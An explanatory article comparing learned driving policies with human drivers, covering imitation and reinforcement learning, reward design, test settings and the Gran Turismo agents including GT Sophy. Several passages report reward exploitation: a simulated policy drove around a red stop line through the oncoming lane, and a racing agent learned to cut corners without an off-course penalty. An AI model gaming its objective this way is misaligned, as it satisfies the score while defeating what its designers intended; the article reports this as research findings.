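# Do learned driving policies outperform human drivers? Evidence from simulators, race tracks and public roads

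## What would it mean for a learned policy to drive better than a person?

A driving policy is the function that turns what a driving system observes into steering, throttle and brake commands, or into a short planned path. Engineers can write a policy by hand as a set of rules, or build an optimiser that works out each manoeuvre from a physical model of the car. A learned policy instead gets its behaviour from training a neural network, a large formula whose numerical settings change until its outputs suit the task. Researchers have trained policies for racing games, radio-controlled cars, simulated city traffic and full-size vehicles. Some have beaten people. GT Sophy, a Sony program, defeated champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo.

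Papers often call a policy that drives better than a person "super-human". *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), a critique of how researchers test AI systems, calls "super-human performance" a vague term. It is vague in driving because both "driving well" and "human" have several meanings.

### How a policy learns to take a bend

A car approaches a tight right-hand bend at 80 km/h, and its driving policy must slow it, turn it in and accelerate out. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a widely used driving simulator, describes a typical setup. Twenty times a second, the policy receives the last quarter-second of camera images, laser-scanner data, readings from the car and points that mark the lane ahead. It returns one number each for throttle, brake and steering. At 80 km/h, the car travels about 1.1 metres between decisions.

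There are two main ways to train the network. It can learn from an expert's demonstrations of the task, or from a reward signal that marks good and bad behaviour (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

Imitation learning trains a network on recorded human drives, adjusting it until its throttle, brake and steering come close to what the driver did at each moment. Copying human driving logs remains the dominant way to train policies that go straight from sensor data to a plan, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026). The best-known weakness of imitation learning is that errors compound. If the policy turns into a bend slightly late and the car runs half a metre wider than any recorded car did, the recordings hold no example of a person recovering from that position, so the next command is likely to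 be worse. Rowe and colleagues regard this weakness as intrinsic to copying and doubt that more recordings alone would cure it.

Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the quality of the training data also limits an imitator's performance by design. This matters if the aim is to drive better than the people who supplied the data. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) note in *TerraZero* that lane following, gentle curves and routine stops fill most logged miles, while near-misses and aggressive cut-ins are scarce. These scarce cases are part of the long tail, the many kinds of rare situation that together cause much of the risk on the road.

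Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no demonstrations. The policy drives, a formula called the reward function scores each moment, and training shifts the network towards actions that led to a higher total score. For the bend on an empty race track, the obvious reward is distance gained along the track. Fuchs and colleagues found that cars trained on this reward alone never braked and scraped along the wall through sharp curves. They added a penalty for touching the wall that grows with the square of the car's speed. With a fixed penalty, the policy either kept hitting the wall or braked to a standstill to avoid any risk of contact.

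A reward function for city streets has more terms. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes one used at the University of Tartu. Reaching the next point on the route adds 0.25. Hitting another vehicle subtracts *C* × (1 + 0.1*v*), where *v* is speed in metres per second and *C* is a weight between 0 and 1. When *C* is 1, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 2, which cancels the reward for reaching eight route points. Other terms cover lane position, harsh acceleration and red lights. Because the policy is trained to maximise this formula, it can exploit loopholes in it. One policy sometimes drove around the red stop line through the oncoming lane, because the simulated line covered only the car's own lane.

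Sisask and colleagues trained their policies in a simulator, where one policy went through 630 years' worth of driving in eight to ten days. Trial and error on this scale would be reckless with real cars.

If there is a second car in the bend, something has to drive it. The simplest method is log replay, which plays back the recorded movements of a real vehicle, but a replayed car will not brake if the policy cuts in front of it. In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other cars. Wu and colleagues note that the traffic then improves along with the policy, so the encounters get harder without anyone designing them. But the policy learns to deal with its own habits, and two copies might settle who goes first through a narrow bend by a convention that no person follows. *SPACeR* (2025), which tries to keep self-play close to human behaviour, warns that policies trained this way may act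 unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

### Simulator, closed track and public road

Where a policy is tested matters as much as how it is trained. A policy can match a person's steering almost perfectly on every recorded frame of a bend and still leave the road when it drives, because its small errors never move the car in the recording. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it sees next. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* likewise notes that its own training measure cannot establish driving competence until the policy drives in closed loop.

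Simulators make closed-loop tests easy to run. Some render camera images at tens of frames per second. Others track only a list of objects with their positions and speeds, and Wu and colleagues report that their simulator of this kind runs more than a million driver-steps per second on one graphics processor. A policy in the second kind usually gets privileged information, meaning exact data about the car, the track or other vehicles that a person or a real car would have to estimate.

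*The use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a guide from the French transport ministry's DGITM, compares the three settings. In a simulator, testers can run the bend thousands of times, vary the conditions and repeat any run exactly, but with lower fidelity. A closed track allows tests with a physical car and real tyres, and testers can still stage dangerous situations. But track tests are slow and expensive, the layout is hard to change, and testers use a dummy in place of a pedestrian. Public roads provide real conditions, but testers control almost nothing, so they can't make a cyclist appear in the middle of the bend or repeat the encounter exactly. Performance often drops when a policy moves from simulation to a physical vehicle, a loss engineers call the sim-to-real gap.

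In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to show that their systems comply, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### Three things that "driving performance" can mean

The oldest measure is the time trial, in which a driver alone on the track tries to set the fastest lap. The driver can use the full width of the track, brakes as late as possible for each bend and drives at the limit of handling, the point at which the tyres can supply no more grip. A failed attempt matters little, especially in a game, because the driver can start again and only the best lap has to count.

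Winning against other racers is a different task from setting a fast lap. The fastest line through a bend may be the wrong one if it leaves a gap for the car behind. The driver also has to judge when to attack, when to yield, and how much contact the stewards will accept. A policy that holds the lap record could still lose places in every race if it has only driven alone.

On a public road, performance mostly means covering many miles without harming anyone. A good driver stays in lane and leaves most of the grip unused, because a stationary van may be just out of sight round the bend. This would be slow in a time trial, but the measure on the road is the rate of crashes, which are rare. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) summarises studies of leased ride-hail cars in San Francisco that put the human rate at one crash per 15,414 miles. Every mile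 counts towards the rate, including those driven tired or in the rain, not just a driver's best.

Some racing skill carries over to public roads, since control near the limit of grip would help a driver who has to swerve on a wet road. But a lap time doesn't measure whether the driver would have noticed the van, and a spotless commuting record is weak evidence of racing ability.

### Which human?

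The word "human" covers an equally wide range. Fuchs and colleagues compared their policy with the recorded personal-best laps of more than 50,000 players, from absolute beginners to World Cup contenders. On one track the fastest player took 76.1 seconds and the median player 82.3. A policy that lapped in 80 seconds would have beaten more than half of the players but been almost four seconds slower than the fastest. A later paper on the same game series, *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024), compares its agent separately with the top 10 per cent of players, the top 1 per cent and the single fastest.

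The choice of which humans to compare against has caused trouble in other fields. Researchers who train programs on Atari video games long scored them on a scale where random play gets 0 per cent and a standard human tester gets 100. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the human world records on that scale and found a median of about 4,400 per cent. A program could therefore double the tester's score and be called "superhuman" while remaining far below the best people.

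On public roads, a learned policy can be compared with anyone from the average driver to an idealised one. The average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive person is a stricter standard. Draft UN rules from January 2026 lean towards the stricter standard and would require at least the level of "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, built a computer model of such a person called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that nobody drives at this level, because everyone looks away from the road at times. The model also gets the best outcome among braking, swerving left and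 swerving right, whereas a person would have to choose one.

*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Nees in which most respondents rated their own driving as above average. A promise that a car is safer than the average driver will not impress people who believe this about themselves.

Even a comparison with one named person can use either their best lap or their typical lap. Fuchs and colleagues invited a driver from the top 1 per cent, whose lap times had a standard deviation of 0.48 seconds. Such a driver's best lap overstates their usual pace, while their average lap includes their mistakes. The comparison also depends on whether the person competes live or was recorded. A live opponent can adapt and try again, but may be driving in unfamiliar conditions. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025)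 used a driver who had placed fifth in the Polish indoor championships for radio-controlled cars, but had him race on a surface whose grip it describes as significantly different from that of normal competitions. Recordings can cover thousands of people at once, but the recorded drivers cannot respond to the policy, and commuters in traffic recordings were trying to get home, unaware that a benchmark would later score their driving.

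### Four things to ask of a super-human claim

Readers can assess a claim that a policy outperforms human drivers by asking which task it performed, which people it was compared with, what information and controls each side had, and how many trials were run.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists the ways in which a contest between a person and a program can be unequal. The two sides may differ in what they perceive, how fast and precisely they can act, how many hours they have practised, what they already know and how much computing power they have. Only the human is affected by nerves and fatigue, but the human usually has more common sense about the world. In a bend, a program may know its distance from the track edge to the centimetre, while a player judges it from a screen. To narrow such gaps, Fuchs and colleagues gave their policy only information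 that a player could perceive or deduce, and limited how far it could turn the wheel between two frames to what a person can manage with a physical steering wheel.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that no contest of this kind can be completely fair, but that an advantage that looks unfair in a game may be extremely desirable in a real application. That seems right for driving. A sensor that covers every direction makes it unfair to compare a program's skill with a champion's, but the same sensor could help a car avoid hitting pedestrians.

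The number of trials matters because luck can decide a short test. If one driver's laps vary by half a second, a gap of a tenth of a second between two single laps is weak evidence. Road safety needs far longer tests. At the San Francisco rate of one crash per 15,414 miles, and assuming that crashes occur independently, a human ride-hail driver would complete a 1,000-mile trial without a crash about 94% of the time. The same result from a policy would be almost no evidence that it drives more safely than a person, so the case for driverless taxis such as Waymo's rests on millions of rider-only miles, driven with nobody in the driver's role.

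A reporting standard from another field shows what full answers would contain. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of AI systems on chemical and biological tasks, developers should report how many people took part in the human comparison, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the one the AI system took.

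## How does a reinforcement learning agent come to lap faster than expert drivers in a simulator?

Tyre grip limits how fast a car can lap, and braking, accelerating and turning all share that grip. *A Sequential Two-Step Algorithm for Fast Generation of Vehicle Racing Trajectories* (Kapania, Subosits and Gerdes, 2019) expresses the limit as a circle, in which the squared braking or driving force plus the squared cornering force cannot exceed (*μF*)², where *F* is the load pressing the tyre onto the road and *μ* is the friction coefficient. A driver who brakes as hard as the tyres allow therefore has no grip left for turning.

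On a flat bend of radius *r*, the highest steady speed is √(*μgr*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With *μ* at 0.95, the value Kapania and colleagues use for a circuit in California, a bend with a 50-metre radius allows about 78 km/h and one with a 100-metre radius about 110 km/h. Drivers can corner faster by taking a wider arc than the road follows. They enter at the outside edge, touch the inside edge at the apex, and return to the outside edge on the way out. This path is called the racing line. The widest arc isn't always the quickest, because it can be longer.

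The braking point depends on the speed the bend allows. On the same tyres, a car arriving at 200 km/h needs about 140 metres to slow to 78 km/h. A driver who brakes too early covers the last part of the straight slowly, and one who brakes too late runs wide. Löckel, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Human Driver Model for Realistic Race Car Simulations*, describe how professionals look for this point, drawing partly on an interview with a race engineer. On a new track, professionals start from braking points they believe are safe and adjust them gradually. The braking point determines the entry speed, which determines the line.

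Engineers can also calculate a fast lap from a physical model of the car. Kapania and colleagues' algorithm alternates between finding the best speeds for a given path and smoothing the path for those speeds. An Audi following its plan lapped the 4.5 km circuit in 138.6 seconds, against 137.7 for a professional's fastest lap. For safety, the plan assumed slightly less grip than the track offered. Errors in the model also slow the car near the limit of grip. *Model predictive control* (MPC), a non-learned method that repeatedly optimises the next few seconds of driving, depends on such a model too. In *A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing with Large-Scale Human Data* (2024), which used the racing simulator Assetto Corsa, an MPC controller was 1.8 to 3.8 seconds a lap slower than the best human on three road circuits.

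Reinforcement learning needs no equations for the tyres. It needs a car to drive, a great deal of practice and a score.

### Turning lap time into a reward

Fuchs and colleagues took this approach in Gran Turismo Sport. Their agent, a program that acts and collects rewards, was the first to beat the fastest recorded human laps in the game's time trials.

Lap time makes a poor reward because the agent, which makes ten decisions a second in training, makes about 760 in a 76-second lap, and it is hard to tell from a single number at the end which of them slowed the car. Fuchs and colleagues therefore projected the car's position onto the centre line of the track and rewarded the distance gained along that line since the previous decision.

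*Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (2025) justifies this reward by comparing it to the dashboard display that shows drivers how far they are ahead of or behind a reference lap. Drivers use the display to see whether a new line through a corner gained or lost time. If the reference is an imaginary car moving along the centre line at constant speed, the change in the gap over each fixed time step depends only on how far the real car has advanced, so rewarding progress is the same as rewarding time gained.

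Progress and lap time still differ in one respect, because training discounts later rewards to make learning steadier. For the Audi in Fuchs and colleagues' tests, each further step into the future multiplied a reward by 0.982, so a metre gained five seconds later counted for about 40% of a metre gained immediately. This reduces the incentive to brake, since braking loses progress now and regains it on the next straight. The wall penalty offsets this bias because it is four times as large at 180 km/h as at 90 km/h.

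### What the agent received, and how it trained

The agent had no camera. Its inputs were:

- the car's velocity and acceleration
- the angle between the car and the track's direction
- its own previous steering command
- a signal for wall contact
- 13 distance readings to the track edge, spread across the half-circle ahead
- the curvature of the track at ten points between 1.0 and 2.8 seconds ahead.

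The agent output a steering angle and a single number ranging from full braking to full throttle. Fuchs and colleagues combined the two pedals because, in recordings, the fastest humans never pressed both at once. The game changed gear automatically, although experienced players mostly prefer to do it themselves.

The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains two kinds of network together. The critic estimates how much discounted reward will follow from a given action in a given situation. The actor, which is the driving policy, shifts towards actions with high estimates. A bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying alternatives, such as braking a little later, so that it doesn't settle on the first approach that works. The algorithm also stores past experience, in this case four million steps, and reuses it for many updates.

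Gran Turismo runs only in real time, so the team collected data in parallel, with 20 cars on each of four PlayStation 4 consoles. The cars started at 100 km/h from points spread evenly around the track, so the agent practised every bend from the start of training. All three training runs in the first setting beat the fastest human lap after 56 to 73 hours. By then the cars had covered an average of 946,453 km per run, or about 200 days of driving.

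### Three time trials against tens of thousands of players

Fuchs and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of three combinations of car and track. Settings A and B use the same circuit, which has an ordinary mix of bends and straights, but the Audi in A has more grip and a higher top speed than the small Mazda in B. Setting C puts the Audi on a harder circuit with long straights and very tight turns. The human times are personal bests from past online competitions with the same car, course, tyres and driving aids.

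| Setting | Agent | Fastest human | Median human | Game's built-in AI | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Audi) | 1:15.913 | 1:16.062 | 1:22.300 | 1:26.899 | 52,303 |
| B (Mazda) | 1:39.408 | 1:39.445 | 1:47.259 | 1:52.075 | 28,083 |
| C (Audi, harder track) | 2:06.701 | 2:07.319 | 2:13.980 | 2:14.252 | 52,335 |

The built-in AI was slower than more than half of the players in every setting. It follows a fixed line that keeps a margin from the walls, which gives it room to recover from errors but tightens the car's path through each bend. It exited some bends up to 50 km/h slower than the agent.

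The agent beat the fastest human by 0.15 seconds in setting A, 0.04 in B and 0.62 in C. Fuchs and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to the faster car and the more demanding track, where people struggle more. A car at 100 km/h covers only about a metre in 0.04 seconds. The researchers tested the agent repeatedly during training and reported its fastest lap, so luck in picking the best version could account for part of the gap in B. It could hardly explain the gap in C, since the agent's lap times in setting A had a standard deviation of only 0.015 seconds.

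The human benchmark is strong for a time trial, because it was the fastest lap among tens of thousands of players. A game update in April 2020 changed the Audi's handling and made the old human times for settings A and C obsolete. After five days of training under the new physics, the agent lapped an updated setting A in 74.686 seconds, while the fastest of 71,005 players took 74.775 seconds.

Later Gran Turismo agents kept the progress reward and added to it. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* follows the design of GT Sophy and adds penalties for cutting corners and erratic steering.

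### Where the time came from

The agent learned a racing line much like the fastest human's, using the full width of the track, although it had no human laps to copy and no planned route to follow. It was faster mainly because it braked later and carried slightly more speed through the bends. Their lines differed in setting C's hairpin, where the human took a wider approach, while the agent used more of the road on the way out and left the corner at a similar speed.

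An expert player, whose laps in two of the settings ranked within the top 0.4% of recorded times, told the researchers that the agent "drives very aggressively". He said he could drive the same line, but that 999 attempts out of 1,000 would hit the wall and ruin the lap. This is consistent with the lap times of the top-1% driver who visited the lab, which were 32 times as variable as the agent's. A person who varies that much has good reason to leave some room at the wall. The evidence suggests that the agent was faster more because it could repeat a risky line without error than because it had found a better one.

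Fuchs and colleagues tried initialising the agent with a policy trained to imitate drivers in the top 1%, but its final lap times were no better than those of an agent trained from scratch, which passed the imitation policy in under an hour. Starting from imitation helped little once the agent had surpassed those drivers through trial and error.

*A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing with Large-Scale Human Data* reports a different result in Assetto Corsa, where adding human laps to the training data improved the agent's best times in a GT3 racing car by 0.5 to 1.1 seconds. The laps came from the 15 people in its comparison group: one professional e-sports driver, four experts, five casual drivers and five beginners. Without a reference path to follow, an agent trained from scratch could not complete a lap, but one trained with human laps could. Each attempt in this experiment ended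 as soon as three wheels left the track, so an agent early in training probably covered little of the circuit by itself, and the human laps provided data on the rest. Beginners' laps sped up early training but led to slower final times than experts' laps did.

Even with human help, the Assetto Corsa agent was not clearly faster than the best human. In a light single-seater the two were about level, with the agent 0.02 seconds slower at Barcelona and 0.23 seconds faster at Monza. In the GT3 car the agent was 0.6 to 0.9 seconds slower on all three circuits. The game's automatic gearbox may have slowed it.

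### An agent as a test driver

Racing teams could use a fast simulated driver to test the many adjustments they make to a car's suspension, aerodynamics and tyres, because testing each version with a professional is slow and expensive. But the 2020 Gran Turismo agent would make a bad tester, because a useful test driver has to go faster when the car gets better. The agent was trained for one car on one track, and when Fuchs and colleagues gave the tyres more grip without retraining it, it lapped a tenth of a second slower.

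In *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*, Subosits, Lee and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute (2024) trained one policy on four versions of a Lexus GT3 race car at once, with the car's settings among the policy's inputs. They used a detailed simulation that professionals use to prepare for races. One version of the car had less front grip, which causes understeer, where the car turns less than the driver intends. Another had less rear grip, which causes oversteer, where the back tends to slide out. A third had more grip at both ends.

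The reward was again progress along the centre line, minus penalties for leaving the track, for sliding the tyres in ways that would wear them out, and for moving the steering wheel or pedals faster than in the human recordings. The last penalty did not apply to sudden releases of the throttle or first presses of the brake. The agent was compared with one professional driver, who knew the simulator extremely well. The table gives best lap times at Fuji Speedway in seconds, with the agent's times averaged over four training runs.

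| Car version | Professional | Agent | Agent's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.38 | 96.63 | 1.75 |
| Understeer | 99.06 | 97.46 | 1.60 |
| Oversteer | 99.13 | 96.90 | 2.23 |
| More grip | 96.82 | 95.76 | 1.06 |

These margins are much larger than those in Gran Turismo, but the agent was compared with one professional who drove a limited number of laps, whereas Fuchs and colleagues compared theirs with the best of more than 50,000 players. A faster professional might have closed some of the gap. The result also depended on the training method. Subosits and colleagues used a variant of soft actor-critic whose critic estimates the whole distribution of possible future rewards, while the standard version estimates only the average. On the same task, the standard version was slower than the professional in all four cars, by 1.1 to 2.1 seconds.

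In the second half of the lap, the agent braked later and harder than the professional, slowed to a lower minimum speed and stayed closer to the inside edge, which shortened its path. It lost part of this gain as it left the corners.

### Why a human-like driver can be worth more than a faster one

Both the agent and the professional were quickest with the extra grip and next quickest in the baseline car. The professional was only 0.07 seconds quicker with understeer than with oversteer, while the agent was more than half a second quicker with oversteer. Subosits and colleagues suggest that the oversteering car may be faster in theory but hard for a person to drive consistently, because it is unstable. An engineer who relied on the agent to choose between these two setups would give the driver a less stable car that was no quicker for him. Subosits and colleagues therefore state their goal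 as "the fastest car for the driver who will be driving it".

Subosits and colleagues then tried three ways of making the agent more like the professional. Adding his laps to the training data had almost no effect. Training the agent to match his steering and pedal inputs made it respond nearly as he had at any recorded moment, but its path over a whole lap was no closer to his. The third method penalised the agent for straying from his average path, more heavily where his own laps varied little. This brought the paths close together and cut the agent's average lap from 96.69 to 96.42 seconds.

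The professional's line was slightly better than the one the agent had found by itself, even though he was more than a second slower in every car. As in Gran Turismo, the agent's advantage seems to have been in execution.

In *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*, Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026) train a policy to maximise progress while keeping its average closeness to a human driving line above a set level. This is a separate team, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and Porsche, though some of its members worked on the 2022 driver model. Training automatically increases the weight on closeness when the policy strays too far and lowers it when the policy is closer than required, so engineers don't have to tune the balance between progress and closeness by hand for each track.

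People don't drive the same line every lap, so Ju and colleagues fitted a statistical distribution to professionals' laps and gave the policy a different line drawn from it each time. The policy also learned to predict its own path over the next stretch of track and earned reward for the predicted progress. The prediction helps because the consequences of entering a corner slightly too fast may not appear for several seconds.

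On the first of three world championship circuits, the constrained policy lapped in 66.23 seconds and averaged 0.29 metres from its human-like reference line. An earlier method with no reward for closeness to the line took 67.21 seconds and was 0.77 metres from it. The constrained policy also beat that method on the other two circuits. On the third, a simpler method with a fixed weight on closeness was 0.37 seconds faster than the constrained policy, but it was 0.73 metres from the line. Gaps of this size matter in racing because the usual difference between first and second in qualifying is under 0.2 seconds, according to Ju and colleagues. They compare the policy's times only with those of other training methods, so their results do not show whether it is faster than professional drivers.

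Ju and colleagues compared the lap times of learned policies with a professional driver's assessment of the same car. The professional drove several versions of the car in a moving-platform simulator and described how each handled. Ju and colleagues picked three of these versions, trained a policy for each, and had every policy drive 50 laps in every version. One version produced the fastest single laps but also the widest spread of times. Another had slightly slower best laps but much more consistent times, which matched the professional's preference for a stable, predictable car.

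The match is based on one driver's comments in one session. The analysis kept only the fastest 100 of the 150 laps for each version, which is standard practice in tests with human drivers but may remove some of the mistakes that make an unstable car hard to race.

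## How did GT Sophy beat champion Gran Turismo players?

The 2020 Gran Turismo agent drove on an empty track, but its successor, GT Sophy, also had to race other cars. Sony AI built GT Sophy with Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the games. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes its training and testing. On 2 July 2021, GT Sophy set faster laps than three of the world's best players, but a team of four GT Sophy cars lost to four human drivers by 86 points to 70. On 21 October, after changes to its training, GT Sophy won the rematch by 104 to 52.

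### How the team trained it

As in 2020, the team gathered experience by running many cars at once, but on a larger scale. A typical run used 10 to 20 PlayStation 4 consoles, with up to 20 cars on each. A computer connected to each console read the state of the game and sent driving commands ten times a second. It also passed the results to a central machine, which updated the neural networks and sent the latest policy back.

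The game supplied exact data about GT Sophy's car, nearby cars and roughly the next six seconds of track. Like the 2020 agent, GT Sophy controlled only the steering and a combined throttle and brake, and it learned without human laps to copy.

Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) gives a timeline for the agent that drove alone. After an hour of training it could complete slow laps, and after eight hours it matched the game's built-in AI. After a day it was close to the top 10% of human players. It needed another eight to ten days to cut the last few seconds from its lap times, and by then its cars had driven for more than 45,000 hours, or about five years.

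The same reinforcement learning method may succeed in one training run and fail in the next. Wurman and colleagues repeated the training 15 times on one track, Lago Maggiore, with different random starting points. Every run produced lap times faster than the best human's. Most took about 10 days, and the slowest took 25.

### Predicting a range of outcomes

GT Sophy's training algorithm, quantile regression soft actor-critic (QR-SAC), extends soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm used to train the 2020 agent. Like the variant that Subosits and colleagues used, QR-SAC has a critic that estimates the whole distribution of future rewards instead of the average.

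Two actions can have the same average reward but different risks. Suppose braking early for a bend reliably earns 50 points of future reward. Braking slightly later earns 56 points nine times in ten, but one time in ten the car slides wide and loses 4. Both choices average 50, so a perfect SAC critic would give them the same score, even though braking later is riskier.

The QR-SAC critic instead outputs 32 numbers for each action, ranging from the worst outcomes to the best. Training moves each number towards a different point in the distribution by penalising high and low guesses unequally. For the number meant to estimate the 90th percentile, the penalty for guessing too low is nine times the penalty for guessing too high by the same amount, so the number settles close to a value that the real outcome exceeds only one time in ten.

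The actor still aims for the highest average, so QR-SAC does not make the car more cautious by design. The benefit comes from what the critic learns. Near the limit of grip, a tiny change in braking can separate a fast exit from a spin, and the average of those two results describes neither. Wurman and colleagues say they adopted QR-SAC to improve the agent's ability to predict this kind of variation.

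QR-SAC also adds up more actual rewards before adding the critic's estimate of later ones. Standard SAC uses the reward from one decision. GT Sophy's October version used the rewards from seven decisions, or 0.7 seconds of driving, which greatly improved performance over the one-decision version.

Wurman and colleagues tested which parts of GT Sophy mattered by removing or changing them one at a time and training five agents in each condition. With plain SAC, GT Sophy would not have been faster than the best human on Lago Maggiore, the track where the gap between GT Sophy and the human players was smallest.

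### Eight terms in the reward

The team kept the progress reward from the 2020 agent as the main term and added seven others. Engineers set each term's weight by hand for each track.

| Term | How the game data determine it |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line since the last decision, or nothing while the car is off course |
| Off-course penalty | Time spent off course, multiplied by the square of the car's speed |
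| Wall penalty | Time spent touching a wall, multiplied by the square of the car's speed |
| Tyre-slip penalty | Grows as the tyres slide in a direction other than the one they point in |
| Passing reward | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, or a loss if the opponent gains |
| Any-collision penalty | A fixed amount for any contact with another car |
| Rear-end penalty | The square of the difference in velocity when the agent hits a car in front |
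| Unsporting-collision penalty | A further fixed amount for contact that the agent probably caused |

The Circuit de la Sarthe, the game's version of the Le Mans track, needed its own mix of rewards and penalties. Cars there exceed 300 km/h, so the team made the off-course penalty grow with speed rather than speed squared, to keep the values from growing too large. It also dropped the tyre-slip penalty at Sarthe and used the unsporting-collision penalty only there.

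Removing the off-course penalty on Lago Maggiore made laps slower and cut the share that stayed within the track limits from 98% to 90%. At Sarthe, an agent without the penalty learned to cut corners. Its laps were faster before penalties, but Sony AI calculates that the game would have added 28 seconds in penalties.

GT Sophy also needed a reward for passing, because an agent that earns points only for progress can follow a fast opponent at a safe distance and collect a large reward without risking a collision. The team therefore rewarded GT Sophy for each metre it gained on any car between 20 metres behind it and 40 metres ahead, and penalised it equally for each metre it lost. The penalty kept the agent from collecting extra points by passing the same car repeatedly and gave it a reason to defend its position.

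### The time trials

The July event began with solo laps by Emily Jones, Valerio Gallo and Igor Fraga in three combinations of car and track. Jones had raced for Audi in the 2020 Gran Turismo Manufacturers Series. Gallo had come second in the 2020 Nations Cup, the game's championship for individual drivers, and went on to win it in 2021. Fraga had won the Nations Cup in 2018 and had also won a championship in real racing cars. Each had 30 minutes to beat GT Sophy's lap and could see its "ghost", an image of the GT Sophy car that they could drive through.

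| Track and car | Driver | Driver's best (s) | GT Sophy (s) | Margin (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside, fast road car | Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 | 1.547 |
| Lago Maggiore, GT3 racing car | Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 | 0.217 |
| Sarthe, Red Bull X2019 | Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 | 1.808 |

A thirty-minute session allows only about nine full laps at Sarthe. A better test is to compare GT Sophy with the best laps that thousands of players had recorded with the same cars in their own time. Wurman and colleagues collected these laps for more than 17,700 players on Lago Maggiore, more than 12,000 on Seaside and almost 9,000 on Sarthe, and had GT Sophy drive 100 laps on each track. On Seaside and Sarthe, all 100 of its laps were faster than the best human lap.

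The result was closer at Lago Maggiore. Sony AI reports that over 200 laps there, GT Sophy's best time was 114.071 seconds and its average was 114.208, with a standard deviation of 0.061. Gallo set the fastest human lap, 114.181 seconds, in August 2021, beating the lap GT Sophy had set against him in July. His lap was also slightly faster than GT Sophy's average, so GT Sophy's typical lap was about as good as the best human lap on record.

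Gallo was the only player in the Lago Maggiore records who had seen GT Sophy's path round the track, and he had improved by 0.285 seconds since the July event. He may have learned from that path or practised more. Jones and Fraga both described learning something new. Jones said that she braked later than GT Sophy for the first turn, but that it left the bend faster and reached the next one before her. At Sarthe, Fraga also caught up slightly by braking later, but then had to brake for longer and came out slower.

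This differs from the 2020 time trials, where it was the agent that braked later and its main advantage seemed to be repeating a risky line without mistakes. GT Sophy was also extremely consistent, but the drivers' comments suggest that it had found better ways through some bends and that people could copy them.

Sony AI also trained an agent for the Nürburgring Nordschleife, a 20.8 km track with more than 150 corners, to check that the method had not been tuned to three car-track combinations. Lewis Hamilton, the seven-time Formula 1 world champion, had lapped it in 5:40.622 in the game. Fraga's best was 5:26.682, and GT Sophy's was 5:22.975. The 14-second gap between Fraga and Hamilton is almost four times the gap between GT Sophy and Fraga, so beating a famous racing driver would have been a much weaker result than beating a specialist player.

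### Why racing against copies of itself was not enough

Self-play has worked well in many games, but Wurman and colleagues found that it alone did not prepare GT Sophy to race people. A human may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. An agent that has raced only copies of itself has never encountered this, so it hits the back of the human's car and the stewards, the race's referees, penalise it. Unlike in chess or Go, where a weak move can only help the opponent, one driver's mistake in a race can earn the other a penalty.

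The team therefore trained GT Sophy against a mixture of the game's slower built-in AI and well-behaved agents from earlier experiments. MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic (2022), in *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship*, compare this mixture with two alternatives. They trained five agents on each and raced them against the October version of GT Sophy at Sarthe:

- Agents that had trained only against the built-in AI were responsible for many collisions and scored modestly.
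- Agents that had trained against crash-prone opponents kept away from other cars, because they had learned that being near one usually ended in contact. They were not competitive.
- Agents that had trained against the mixture scored best and behaved best.

None of the three groups trained by pure self-play, so the argument against pure self-play relies on the team's experience rather than a measured comparison.

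GT Sophy also couldn't learn some skills from ordinary races because the chances to practice them were too rare. In a slingshot pass, a car follows closely behind another to reduce air resistance, builds up speed and swings out to overtake. This needs an opponent in the right place on a long straight, which might happen a few times in a race or not at all. If the opponents in training always kept to the right, GT Sophy would learn to pass only on the left, and a human could block it by driving on the left.

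The team staged the rare situations in training. A retired competitive Gran Turismo driver helped identify the moments on each track most likely to decide a race. For slingshot practice, a simple controller held the car in front to a chosen path, such as the left side of the straight. Other scenarios placed GT Sophy in every position on the starting grid, or sent it into a tight series of bends among several cars. At Sarthe, when GT Sophy lost control during a test, the system saved the moment just before and started further practice from it.

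The algorithm learns from randomly sampled batches of stored experience, and the agent could forget how to slipstream if a few batches in a row contained little of it. To prevent this, the team split the stored experience into eight to ten tables, one for each kind of scenario, and drew a fixed share of every batch from each. Wurman and colleagues found that the agent was less competitive without the separate tables, the staged scenarios or the passing reward.

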